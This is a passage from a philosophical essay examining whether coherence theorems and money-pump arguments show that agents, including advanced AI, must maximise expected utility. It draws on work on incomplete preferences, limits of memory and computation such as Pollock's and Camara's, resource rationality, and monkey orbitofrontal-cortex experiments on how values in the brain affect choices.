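Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that his demonstrations aren't proofs, and he refers readers to the mathematical literature for the theorems. Thornley examined those theorems and found that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's nor Savage's concerns dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's credences, and an agent with perfect credences could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility, directly connects undominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy.

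Some critics replied that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that people use the term loosely for any result linking good behaviour to consistency. But Arbital's *Coherence theorems* does make the strong claim that if an agent's behaviour fits no consistent overall ranking, "the agent must be executing dominated strategies", and it says this is broadly what such theorems show. The argument about AI also needs the strong claim as a premise, so the looser definition doesn't help it.

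Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments, rather than theorems, to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. He defends continuity with an argument that he grants is only almost a money pump. Thornley objects that the pump for completeness fails against an agent who never chooses anything they rank below an option they have already turned down. Once Ines has given up A+ for B, this policy stops her from swapping B for A, so she can't lose the dollar.

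Thornley also shows that the policy never forces Ines to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can look ahead. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, and she preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, she would then also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so if she had looked ahead, she would have kept X.

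Sami Petersen developed a formal rule along these lines in "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences" (2023), which applies to whole plans. Ines can plan to keep A+, to swap once and keep B, or to swap twice and finish with A. She ranks the third plan below the first, so she may start on either of the other two, as long as she then carries it through. Petersen aimed to show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies this way without filling the gaps in its preferences.

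One reply is that gaps in preferences close in practice. After Ines has given up A+ for B and refused A, she behaves like someone who ranks B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A. An observer who cares only about behaviour might say that her preferences are now complete. But if she had started with B and been offered only A, she might well have swapped, and would then have behaved like someone who ranks A at least as high as B. No complete ranking of the three fits what she would do in both situations. An observer could still find a utility function that fits everything she does by counting her past choices as part of each outcome, but a function of that kind exists for any behaviour.

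The policy does depend on options that Ines can no longer reach, so it violates Gustafsson's separability principle. This would be a serious objection in Tomas's case, because being resolute required him to turn down a cup he preferred. The objection is much weaker against Ines, because her preferences leave her free to take either A or B, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't use her memory to choose between them. Thornley seems to be right about completeness, and the consequences for Gustafsson's project are large, because his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume it, though, and Thornley's policy does not help Tomas, whose strict preferences are not transitive.

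Ines has no complete ranking, but her choices fit together over time because she has a partial ranking, remembers what she has turned down and has a policy for using that memory. If Yudkowsky's claim were true, observers could describe any agent that avoids such losses as if it had a complete set of consistent values, but he doesn't infer that the agent contains one. He describes a hospital administrator whose spending saves as many lives as possible, and who therefore acts as if he put a consistent price on a life. Yudkowsky says this doesn't show that the administrator has any such figure in his head.

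### Bad sequences without a bad choice

Hedden argues that a series of choices can leave an agent worse off without being a sign that something is wrong with the agent. Everyone else in the dispute so far has treated it as such a sign. In his version of the money pump, which he credits to Tom Dougherty, someone owns an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie. He prefers apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple. Whatever he does, he will be offered three trades, each costing him 10 cents: his cherry pie for a blueberry pie, a blueberry pie for an apple pie, and an apple pie for a cherry pie. Each trade improves his collection by his own standards, whatever he does about the other two. He accepts them all and ends up with the same three kinds of pie and 30 cents less.

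Hedden compares this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners would each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. We don't conclude that either prisoner, or the pair, was irrational, because neither could choose for both. In Hedden's view, a person's options at a given moment are only the decisions he can make at that moment. If the owner of the pies couldn't control his later decisions, or didn't believe he could, refusing all three deals was never one of his options, and each decision he made was reasonable given his preferences. If he knew he could bind himself to refuse all three, it was irrational not to.

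Gustafsson answers that the prisoners have difficulty because they want different things. Tomas wants the same things at every offer and knows what he did before, so he should have no trouble coordinating with himself. Gustafsson also says that the pump is meant to criticize the structure of Tomas's preferences, not any particular choice. Given those preferences, paying the 10 cents may well be the best thing for him to do. This reply is good as long as his preferences stay the same, which Gustafsson stipulates.

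Preferences change over time in another of Hedden's cases, which he takes from Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist who will inherit $100,000 at 60, when he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he prefers to sign whatever he does later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right whatever he did earlier. The two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would have preferred to keep the money. Foreseeing the later gift doesn't help him, because it gives him even more reason to offset it.

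The nobleman can satisfy every axiom at 20 and again at 60, and still waste his whole inheritance. An agent's acts on different days fit together only if its preferences last from one day to the next or it can bind its later self. The axioms require neither. A theorist who explains Mira's packing by her coherence is therefore also assuming that she still wants to go.

Hedden suggests that circular preferences may still be irrational, for a reason unrelated to money pumps. If Tomas had more reason to want A than B, and more reason to want B than C, he couldn't also have more reason to want C than A, because "more" is transitive. So he can't have adequate reasons for all three preferences. This is close to Kolodny's view that incoherence is only a sign that an agent has failed to respond to reasons.

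### From possible losses to actual coherence

If Gustafsson is right, circular preferences are irrational, but that wouldn't explain why anyone's preferences are free of cycles. He says his argument isn't meant to show that such preferences are likely to do harm. He needs only the possibility of a money pump, because he thinks whether people are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He also counts any loss as sufficient, however small. For losses to explain actual coherence, they have to occur and be large enough to matter, and something has to change the agent in response.

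Adam Bales raised two problems for arguments about AI in "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (2023). An agent may rarely be offered trades that would exploit it, and protecting itself from them may cost more than it saves. Suppose a trading program with cyclic preferences loses 10 cents to a money pump once in every 10,000 trades, an average of a thousandth of a cent per trade. If checking each trade for conflicts with all the others costs more than that, a firm that keeps its most profitable programs will keep this one over one that checks.

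The pressure towards coherence that Grace describes could work in several ways. Traders who lose money by acting on cyclical preferences might go out of business. A learning system might receive lower rewards whenever it traded in a circle, though it would have to trace the loss to a series of trades that each looked like an improvement. Tomas might notice that he has the same coffee and less money, and reconsider his preferences. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, points out that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could frustrate, so a system without such preferences would not be under this pressure.

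Losing money also doesn't fully determine how the agent will change. Tomas could stop his losses by giving up any one of his three preferences, or by refusing to deal with the waiter. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings. There are at least six consistent ways to rank three of them, and a money pump gives no reason to choose one over another. Losses give an agent reason to resolve only the conflicts that cause them, so it could become consistent about coffee and stay inconsistent about everything it never trades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers could build AI systems like this on purpose, with locally coherent preferences that no single utility function represents.

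Even strong, constant pressure acts only on what an agent does. The travel company from the earlier example could make thousands of look-up machines with random answers and scrap every machine whose advice loses its customers money. After enough rounds, the surviving machines' answers would be as coherent as the calculator's. The losses would explain this coherence, but none of the machines would contain a utility for the money.

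## Whether a finite system can store and compute coherent preferences

A look-up machine with only 202 rows can have coherent preferences about train tickets. A machine that ranked every holiday a customer might describe would need a row for each combination of destination, season, price, companions and weather, and every new feature would at least double the number of rows. Decision theory requires a ranking on this scale, because an agent's preferences have to cover prospects it has never considered. Brains and computers have limited memory and time, so they may be unable to store such a ranking, or to work out what it implies before they have to act.

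### Pollock's argument about storage

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, considers an agent that stores its values as a preference ranking and calculates utilities from the ranking when it needs them. Ramsey and Savage showed that the calculation is possible in principle. Pollock argues that nobody could build such an agent for a complex environment, because the ranking would be too large for the agent to store.

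Suppose only 30 features of the world matter to the agent, such as whether the day is warm or whether the agent is at the sea, and each is either present or absent. The agent can save space by leaving out everything else. If Tuesdays make no difference to it, it doesn't need to rank warm Tuesdays separately from warm days. But it still has to rank the combinations of the 30 features. Pollock puts their number at 2⁶⁰, which he gives as about 8 × 10¹⁹. He compares this with the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that human memory holds about 10⁹ bits.

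Pollock's figures are too high. The number 2⁶⁰ is actually about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and it includes contradictory descriptions, such as a day that is both warm and not warm. If a description must say whether each of the 30 features is present, there are 2³⁰ descriptions, about a billion. If it may omit features, each one can be present, absent or unmentioned, which gives 3³⁰ descriptions, about 2 × 10¹⁴.

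Even the shorter list is too long for the memory that Landauer estimated, though not by a huge margin. Recording the order of a billion items takes about 31 billion bits, and a list for 25 features would fit. Landauer's figure may be too low. If each of the brain's hundred trillion or so synapses (the connections between nerve cells) stored five bits, memory would be 500,000 times larger. But the longest list that fits would then cover only 43 features instead of 25, because each additional feature more than doubles the space required. Pollock thinks that at least 150 features matter to a human being, and probably far more. With 150 features, even the shorter list would exceed both estimates of memory.

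| What the agent records | 30 features | 150 features |
|---|---|---|
| The order of all full descriptions | 1.1 × 10⁹ items | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ items |
| The order of all full and partial descriptions | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ items | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ items |
| A number for each feature's presence and absence | 60 items | 300 items |

Pollock proposes that agents store values in the way the last row describes. The agent values a combination by adding up the numbers for its features. When the sum would be wrong, the agent stores the right value for that combination as an exception. In his example, someone likes vanilla ice cream, but much less after a dill pickle. Suppose the ice cream is worth 5 and the pickle 2. The sum is 7, but the pickle followed by the ice cream is worth only 3, so the agent stores 3 for that sequence and uses it instead of the sum.

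When two exceptions overlap, Pollock subtracts the value they share. Suppose ice cream is worth 5, ice cream on a hot day 8, and ice cream after a pickle 3. Ice cream on a hot day after a pickle is then worth 8 + 3 − 5 = 6, because the 5 for the ice cream would otherwise be counted twice. If 6 is wrong, that combination gets its own entry.

This method works only if exceptions are fairly rare, but it can handle many of them. At 32 bits a number, values for every pair among 150 features would take about 1.4 million bits, and values for every set of three would take about 140 million, both within Landauer's figure of a billion bits. Values for every set of four would take about ten billion, which is too many. The method therefore fails only if an agent's tastes depend, in many irregular ways, on four or more features at once.

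Pollock adds that a sophisticated agent can't have all its values from the start. To value democracy, for instance, it needs the concept of democracy, which it can hardly have without knowing a good deal about the world. He concludes that the agent's set of values must grow as it learns. So even on his proposal, an agent has attitudes only to combinations of features it can already represent, which is fewer than decision theory requires.

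### Rankings that are not lists

Pollock thinks his argument shows that the basic record of value in human beings is not a ranking. Positions in a ranking can't be added. If an agent ranks warm days above cold ones and the sea above the city, those rankings don't determine whether it would prefer a cold day at the sea or a warm day in the city.

Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that efficiency cannot settle whether the mind's basic attitudes are comparative, like preferences, or concern one thing at a time, like desires. He leans towards preferences because they make some observed patterns of choice easier to explain.

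Pollock seems to be right about efficiency, because a ranking doesn't have to be a list. Suppose an agent compares two holidays by checking 30 features in a fixed order of importance, starting with warmth and then being at the sea, and stops at the first feature on which they differ. Storing the order and whether the agent likes or dislikes each feature takes about 140 bits. That is enough to rank all billion combinations completely and transitively, without assigning a value to any of them. More flexible schemes often leave some pairs of options unranked. These include the CP-nets that Craig Boutilier and colleagues described in 2004, which store conditional preferences like "red wine with meat, white wine with fish". Pollock's argument therefore excludes agents that store their preferences as a list, but not agents that store a rule for generating them.

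Pollock also wants numbers because an agent evaluating a plan must weight the values of its outcomes by their probabilities, and the 30-feature rule doesn't rank gambles. This is a good point, but it doesn't save the storage argument. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a rule that also ranked gambles and satisfied all four axioms would determine a utility function. We could then describe the agent as storing either preferences or utilities, and the number of bits wouldn't determine which description was correct. The wider dispute continues on other grounds. *Preference as Desire* argues that desire is the basic attitude and that preferences are comparisons of desires, while Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, starts from preferences.

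Both the numbers and the rule depend on the agent's tastes having some pattern, which the axioms don't require. Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations, which an agent could rank in 40,320 ways without ties. All of these rankings are complete and transitive, but only 96 of them can come from adding up a number for each feature. The agent can produce the others by storing exceptions, but this takes more entries.

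With 30 features, even exceptions usually don't help. There are about 2 to the power of 31 billion possible rankings of the full descriptions, but a billion bits can hold only about 2 to the power of one billion different records. So almost every ranking is too irregular to fit, whatever code the agent uses.

So a finite agent can have a rich ranking only if its tastes are regular enough to compress. Human tastes may well be that regular, since people who like warmth tend to like it both in the city and by the sea.

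Limited storage also makes look-up tables a poor model of anything that makes many different decisions. The table in Block's conversation machine would need more rows than any physical object could hold. Whatever produces a person's choices must therefore reuse the same stored parts across many decisions. Those parts might be utilities, but they might also be rules such as "buy below 40 per cent".

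### Consistency, inference and planning

An agent could store a value for every prospect and still be unable to find its best act in time. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every known exact method takes time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.

A truth table can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It has a row for every way the basic propositions could be true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Each additional proposition doubles the number of rows. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. It could not finish the table for 138 independent propositions.

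Coherence requires this kind of consistency, because an agent that is certain of every belief in an inconsistent set breaks the rules of probability. Much better methods than truth tables exist for checking consistency, but nobody has found one that is fast for every set of beliefs. This problem, called satisfiability, belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. A fast method for satisfiability would give fast methods for the whole family. The conjecture that no such method exists is known as P ≠ NP.

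Storage is a problem for credences too. An agent with a separate credence in every combination of truth values for 30 propositions would need about a billion numbers. A Bayesian network saves space by recording only how each proposition depends directly on a few others. If each depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough.

But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating a probability from such a network is, in general, at least as hard as satisfiability. His proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each basic proposition has a probability of one half, like a coin toss, and a final proposition is true exactly when the formula is true. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (C or not A)" is true in four of the eight equally likely cases, so the final proposition has a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0 exactly when the formula can never be true, so anyone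 who could always calculate it quickly could also quickly tell whether a formula can be true.

Planning is harder still if the agent can't observe everything. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that an agent that always knows the state of the world can find its best plan in time that grows only moderately with the number of states. For an agent with partial observations, even planning a limited number of steps ahead is at least as hard as satisfiability and probably much harder, because the best act may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. If Mira hears either good or bad news about the strike talks every day for 30 days, a complete plan has to cover about a billion possible sequences of news.

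The number of states is a problem even for the fully informed agent. Pollock points out that a world with just 300 two-valued features has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. He thinks this is why agents have goals. An agent that can't compare all possible futures can still pick something it would like to be true, look for plans that would make it true, and check whether their side effects outweigh the benefit.

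### Which coherent preferences an agent could act on

The results of Cooper and of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concern particular ways of representing beliefs and plans. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara asks which coherent preferences any agent could act on in a reasonable time. His only assumption about how the agent chooses is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could make the same choices.

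In Camara's model, an agent faces many decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of a hundred companies. Each decision is a choice between lotteries, and the agent may choose any combination of options. With two options for each of 100 decisions, there are only 200 lotteries to describe but about 10³⁰ ways to combine them. Camara calls an agent's choices tractable if the time needed to make them grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description. This standard is generous, since even the hundredth power would count. He calls the choices rational if they maximise the expectation of some continuous utility function.

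One of his examples is a shopper who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each kind of fruit, she chooses between a lottery that gives her a piece if a coin lands heads and one that gives her a piece if it lands tails. If there are two kinds, she should choose heads for one and tails for the other, so that she is sure to eat. If she considered each kind separately, she could just as reasonably choose heads twice, which would leave her hungry half the time.

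Coordinating the lotteries is easy with two fruits and one coin but soon becomes difficult. Suppose there are three fruits and four equally likely events.

| | First option pays in | Second option pays in |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | event 1 | event 2 |
| Pear | events 1 and 4 | event 3 |
| Plum | event 2 | events 3 and 4 |

The shopper is certain to eat only if she takes the second option for the apple, the first for the pear and the second for the plum. Each of the other seven combinations leaves her hungry in at least one event.

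This puzzle follows Camara's method for turning a logic problem into a menu. Each fruit stands for a proposition, and its two options stand for "true" and "false". Each event stands for a statement about two of the propositions. Event 1, for example, stands for "apple or pear", and event 2 for "plum or not apple". An option provides fruit in every event whose statement it makes true. The shopper's chance of eating is therefore the share of statements that come out true, so the best combination of options makes as many statements true as possible. In the 1970s, computer scientists proved that no method can find the best combination quickly for every list of such statements unless P = NP. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists thought that P and NP are different.

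Camara then extends the recipe to other utility functions. He first assumes that the agent's preferences are symmetric, meaning that it doesn't matter which decision yields which result. Two decisions interact if, for some results a and b, and with everything else held fixed,

u(a, a) + u(b, b) ≠ u(a, b) + u(b, a)

For the shopper, let a be one fruit and b be none. The left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1, so her decisions interact. Camara proves that any interaction of this kind is enough to build an intractable menu. If no decisions interact, the utility function must be a sum of separate terms:

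u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

So if P ≠ NP, an agent with symmetric preferences can be both coherent and tractable only if its utility function has this form. Such an agent loses nothing by making each decision without regard to the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classed 68 to 78 per cent of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers.

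This is a severe restriction. An investor who cares only about her total income, and values it by its square root, satisfies all four axioms and is averse to risk in an ordinary way. But the square root of a total is not a sum of separate terms, so no tractable method will always find her best portfolio. The only functions of total income that can be written as such a sum are linear, and an investor whose function is linear doesn't mind risk.

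Camara's next theorems drop symmetry and rely on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. They allow decisions to interact, as long as the interactions aren't too frequent. In his example, someone is deciding where to live and what to buy. She would want snow boots more in Chicago and petrol more in Los Angeles. She can work out what she would buy in each city, one product at a time, and then compare the cities. With five cities and 20 products, each of which she may buy or not, this takes 200 valuations instead of one for each of more than five million combinations. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing.

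To set a limit on how much decisions can interact, he draws a dot for each decision and a line between any two whose values can't be separated. He looks for the largest set of dots, all joined to one another, that he can produce by deleting dots and merging neighbours. The size of this set can grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of decisions, so going from 100 decisions to 10,000 only doubles the permitted size.

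Mira's choices meet this condition. Her decisions about her ticket, packing and hotel bear on one another because they all depend on whether she is going, so she can settle each on the assumption that she goes and then decide whether to go. Camara's theorems show that an agent with limited time can be coherent across many decisions, but only if most of those decisions have little bearing on one another. One utility function could still govern everything Mira does, but it would have to treat most of her decisions as separate from one another.

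### Doing well without being coherent

Suppose the investor cares about the square root of her total income. She can't always find her best portfolio. She could choose as if she had a simpler utility function, which would keep her choices coherent, or she could use a method that gets reasonably close to her real goal. Camara proves that, for many goals, these two policies lead to very different results.

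His proof relies on a trap, which we can illustrate with 98 investments and 100 equally likely events. Each investment comes in two versions. The first pays 1 in a single event unique to that investment, and the second pays 1 in either of two events shared by all the investments. If the investor considers each investment separately, she always picks the second version, because it doubles her chance of a payment. She then has a 0.02 chance of receiving 98 and otherwise gets nothing. Her utility is the square root of the total payment, which is about 9.9 for a payment of 98, so her expected utility is about 0.2.

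A greedy method makes the first decision as if there were no others, the second given the first, and so on. It picks the shared events for the first investment. A second payment in the same events would add only 0.41 to the investor's utility, so the method picks a separate event for each of the remaining 97. Her expected utility is then 0.99, about five times as high. With 9,998 investments, her expected utility would be about 50 times as high.

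Camara shows that if a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true, every tractable agent that satisfies the axioms has some trap of this sort. As the number of decisions grows, the share of the best possible result that such an agent can guarantee shrinks toward zero. The greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible result, as long as additional gains are worth less the more the agent already has. But the greedy method gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which violates continuity, so no continuous utility function fits its choices.

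Money pumps suggested that incoherence harms an agent, but Camara's result shows that coherence can too, because an agent with limited time must either give up the axioms or risk doing very badly by its own standards. Camara compares what agents are guaranteed to achieve, however, and someone who considers each investment separately may do perfectly well with an ordinary portfolio.

### Rare worst cases and rough answers

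Some object that humans are not Turing machines, and Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that they don't have to be. If someone could always make the choices he calls intractable, we could solve any hard problem by turning it into a menu and reading the solution off her choice, and it would be very surprising if a shopper could do that.

A better objection is that the worst cases may hardly ever occur, and practice gives this some support. Cherniak's imaginary computer cannot complete a truth table for 138 propositions, but engineers checking chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands. Camara imagines a method that takes a minute in 99 per cent of cases and a year in the rest. A sensible agent would run it for a minute and settle for an inferior option if it had not finished. Camara agrees that this is reasonable, but notes that the agent no longer maximises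 expected utility in every case, so critics of worst-case analysis should relax the definition of rationality rather than the definition of tractability. An interpreter like Buchak's could still treat the agent as nearly coherent, but to explain why it is coherent in some cases and not in others, the interpreter would have to mention the time limit and whatever makes most cases easy.

Camara also observes that an agent can memorise the best choice for any finite collection of menus, so an agent that only ever faces finitely many menus could in principle be both quick and perfectly coherent. But it would have to store the answers, and by Pollock's argument it can store only a limited number. Computing values as they are needed takes less memory but more time. An agent with many decisions that interact in irregular ways is likely to have too little memory for the first method and too little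 time for the second.

In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that computing credences is often intractable even if agents need only approximately correct ones. In Cooper's network, for example, an estimate that is always within a factor of ten of the true probability must be 0 when that probability is 0 and above 0 otherwise, so computing it would still determine whether the formula can be true.

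Getting within about a percentage point is much easier, since the agent can simulate the coin tosses ten thousand times and count. But this stops working if the agent has to take unlikely evidence into account. If the evidence turns up in only one simulation in a billion, nearly all the simulations are useless. Kwisthout and his colleagues don't deny that brains use approximate methods, but they argue that anyone who appeals to such methods has to show which features of the problems people face make the methods fast.

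Accurate estimates don't have to be coherent either. Suppose the true chance of a strike is 0.2, and Mira separately estimates the chance of a strike at 0.21 and of no strike at 0.81. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but they sum to 1.02. If she were willing to bet at those odds, a bookmaker could sell her both bets for a total of 1.02 and would owe her exactly 1 whether or not there was a strike.

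### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could apply his theory to a complete description of the world. He said that even planning a picnic this way was beyond human power, so he recommended applying the theory to small worlds, which leave out most of what might matter. Mira's table, with its two states and three outcomes, is a small world, and within it she can easily satisfy every axiom.

Savage recognised that a small world can be coherent and still give the wrong credences. Suppose Mira's credence in a strike is 0.5, and a strike would oblige her to work overtime, leaving her only a quarter of the free time to enjoy either the trip or the money. Her table omits overtime, so it gives each outcome the same value in both states. She is like the Mira who cares four times as much about everything if there is no strike, and Savage's method wrongly gives her a credence of 0.2. Savage thought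 people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he admitted he could not find a practical test for it.

Small worlds also don't integrate an agent's attitudes. To check that she values the money equally when thinking about tickets and about her savings, Mira would have to combine the two small worlds. Combining many of them brings back the large problem she was trying to avoid.

### Judging the method instead of the choice

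In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which assesses an agent's program rather than its individual acts. A program meets the standard if no other program that could run on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in the environments the agent will face. The standard is coherent because it uses one utility function and one set of probabilities, but the program doesn't have to contain either. On a slow machine, the best program might be a short list of rules or a greedy method like Camara's.

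Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) apply a similar idea to human psychology in what they call resource-rational analysis. They ask which way of thinking would make the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, and compare the answer with what people do. Research by Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) suggests that people often do best by imagining very few possibilities and acting on those.

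Suppose Mira can't calculate expected utilities but can picture how her week might go, and each week she pictures has a one in five chance of containing a strike. She pictures one week and buys the ticket unless it contains a strike. She buys with probability 0.8, so her expected utility is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. Calculating and always buying would give her 0.8. If she pictured three weeks and bought when at most one contained a strike, she would get about 0.779. But if the time and trouble of picturing each week lowers her utility by 0.01, the two extra weeks aren't worth picturing, because they add about 0.019 and take away 0.02.

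This way of choosing is sensible but not coherent. One time in five, Mira turns down a ticket that she buys the other four times, though the price, the odds and her tastes are the same. No single ranking fits both choices unless the options are equally good, and by her own utilities they aren't. Resource rationality can explain why she would use such a method and why her choices usually turn out well. If the explanation uses her utilities, they serve as the standard by which evolution, learning or her own reflection selected the method. Selecting a method is also hard, because there are far more possible methods than options in any one decision, so we should expect the selection to produce good methods rather than the best one.

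In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argues that an agent should evaluate each plan by what it would add to a master plan, which contains all the plans the agent has already adopted. There may be no best master plan, and no real agent could find it if there were, so the agent should adopt a good one and improve it whenever it comes across something better. This only requires comparing its current master plan with the alternative it has just thought of, so the agent doesn't need a ranking that includes plans it will never think of.

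## Whether values in the brain cause choices

Pollock's agent needs stored values that affect what it does, though it doesn't need to rank every plan. An engineer could check whether the travel company's calculator had such a value by changing the stored number and seeing whether the answers change. Neuroscientists have tried a similar test with monkeys. They look for nerve cells whose activity follows how much the animal values an option, whatever kind of option it is. Then they alter that activity and see whether the animal's choices change as they would if the value had changed.

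Neither step alone shows that values in the brain cause choices. Brain activity that tracks value might have no effect on the choice, just as a sentence that the calculator prints beside its answer has no effect on the answer. A current that makes a monkey take the left-hand drink may do so only by affecting its eye movements.

### Cells that follow the value of a drink

Much of this research concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eye sockets. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single cells there while monkeys chose between two juices. In the usual version of the task, coloured squares appear on both sides of a screen. Their colour indicates the type of juice and their number indicates the amount. The monkey looks towards the offer it wants and receives that juice.

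Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to one drop of peppermint tea, but takes three drops of tea as often as one drop of grape juice. One drop of grape juice is then worth three drops of tea to it. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, estimates this figure by fitting a curve to all the choices in a session. In its simplest form the curve is

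P(tea) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ · log(drops of tea / drops of grape juice))

Here Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, and 0 into one half. The monkey is therefore indifferent when the ratio of drops is exp(−a₀/a₁). If a₀ is −4.4 and a₁ is 4, this ratio is 3, and the monkey takes four drops of tea over one of grape juice about 87 per cent of the time. If a₀ and a₁ are both halved, the ratio is still 3, but the monkey takes the tea only about 72 per cent of the time. So the curve measures the relative value of the drinks to the monkey separately from how erratically it chooses.

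*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of cells found in the recordings. Suppose one drop of grape juice is worth three drops of tea to the monkey, and it takes four drops of tea over one drop of grape juice. "Offer value" cells for grape juice respond to its value of 3, and those for tea to its value of 4, whichever drink the monkey takes. "Chosen value" cells respond to the 4, the value of the drink it took. "Chosen juice" cells respond only to which drink it took, in this case tea. None of these responses depends on which side of the screen each offer was on.

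In later experiments, the activity of cells in the same region also followed trade-offs between the amount of juice and the delay or effort involved in getting it. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells' activity followed the value implied by this trade-off. This is roughly what we would expect from a signal of value across different goods.

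Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that the cells for one juice responded the same way whichever juice was the alternative. As Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out, choices that come from such cells must be transitive. A monkey could prefer apple juice to grape, grape to tea and tea to apple only if the value of at least one drink changed with the alternative. If they are right, this causally explains one kind of coherence, and the monkey doesn't need to notice or correct conflicts between its preferences.

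### Raising a value with an electric current

To test whether these cells affect choices, Shi, Sébastien Ballesta, Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa passed small currents into the orbitofrontal cortex of three male rhesus monkeys. They published the experiments in *Nature* in 2020, and Shi's thesis reports them in detail.

The researchers could not use the obvious test, stimulating only the cells for grape juice to see whether the monkey takes more of it, because cells for the two juices lie mixed together and a current affects both. They relied instead on an earlier finding that the cells adapt to the range of values on offer. If the grape juice offers are worth between 0 and 9 in one session and between 0 and 18 in another, the cells cover both ranges with the same range of firing rates. Each extra spike therefore represents twice as much value in the second session.

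Suppose that, measured in drops of tea, the grape juice offers range from 0 to 9 and the tea offers from 0 to 6, and that each group's firing rises by 12 spikes a second over its range. One extra spike a second stands for 0.75 of a drop in the grape juice cells and half a drop in the tea cells. A current that adds two spikes a second to both groups should raise the value of the grape juice by 1.5 and the value of the tea by 1. One drop of grape juice should then match 3.5 drops of tea instead of 3. If the tea offers went up to 12, the same current should lower the figure to 2.5. In general,

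change in relative value = (δr / Δr) · (ΔV_A − ΔV_B)

where δr is the extra firing, Δr is the full range of firing, and ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of value of the two juices, measured in units of juice B.

The researchers tested this prediction on two of the monkeys. In about half the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamperes for the whole second that both offers were on the screen. Over 96 sessions, the current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation between sessions that the ranges accounted for, about 28 per cent in the first monkey and 8 per cent in the second, so most of the variation had other sources. The effect also appeared in 33 pairs of sessions in which the researchers kept the same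 juices and electrode position and changed only the amounts on offer. Monkeys normally respond faster when they choose something more valuable, and the current generally made them respond faster.

A general disturbance can't easily explain this result, because a distracted monkey would have no reason to favour whichever juice had the wider range that day. If the brain only compared the firing of the two groups, equal increases would cancel out and the choices wouldn't change. Whatever part of the brain uses the signal must therefore take the ranges into account.

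In the other experiment, two of the monkeys saw the offers one after the other, for half a second each. Currents of 100 microamperes or more during either offer pushed choices towards the other one. The researchers think that a strong current triggers spikes that collide with the cells' natural ones, so the cells no longer carry the value of the juice on the screen. The bias was statistically clear over 29 sessions with current during the first offer and 25 with current during the second, but it could be small. In the session Shi uses as an illustration, the fitted curve implies that the current raised the chance of taking the second of two equally good offers from about 51 to 53 per cent. The strong current also made choices more erratic, but only when it came during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two.

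### Disturbing the comparison without changing the values

Strong currents can spread to nearby nerve fibres, so the erratic choices might have come from a disturbance elsewhere in the brain. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa therefore tried currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes on the same two monkeys (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, 2022). When they applied the current during the second offer, in 42 sessions, choices became more erratic, but the relative value of the juices and the preference for the first or second offer hardly changed. Current during the first offer, in 49 sessions, did not make choices more erratic than usual.

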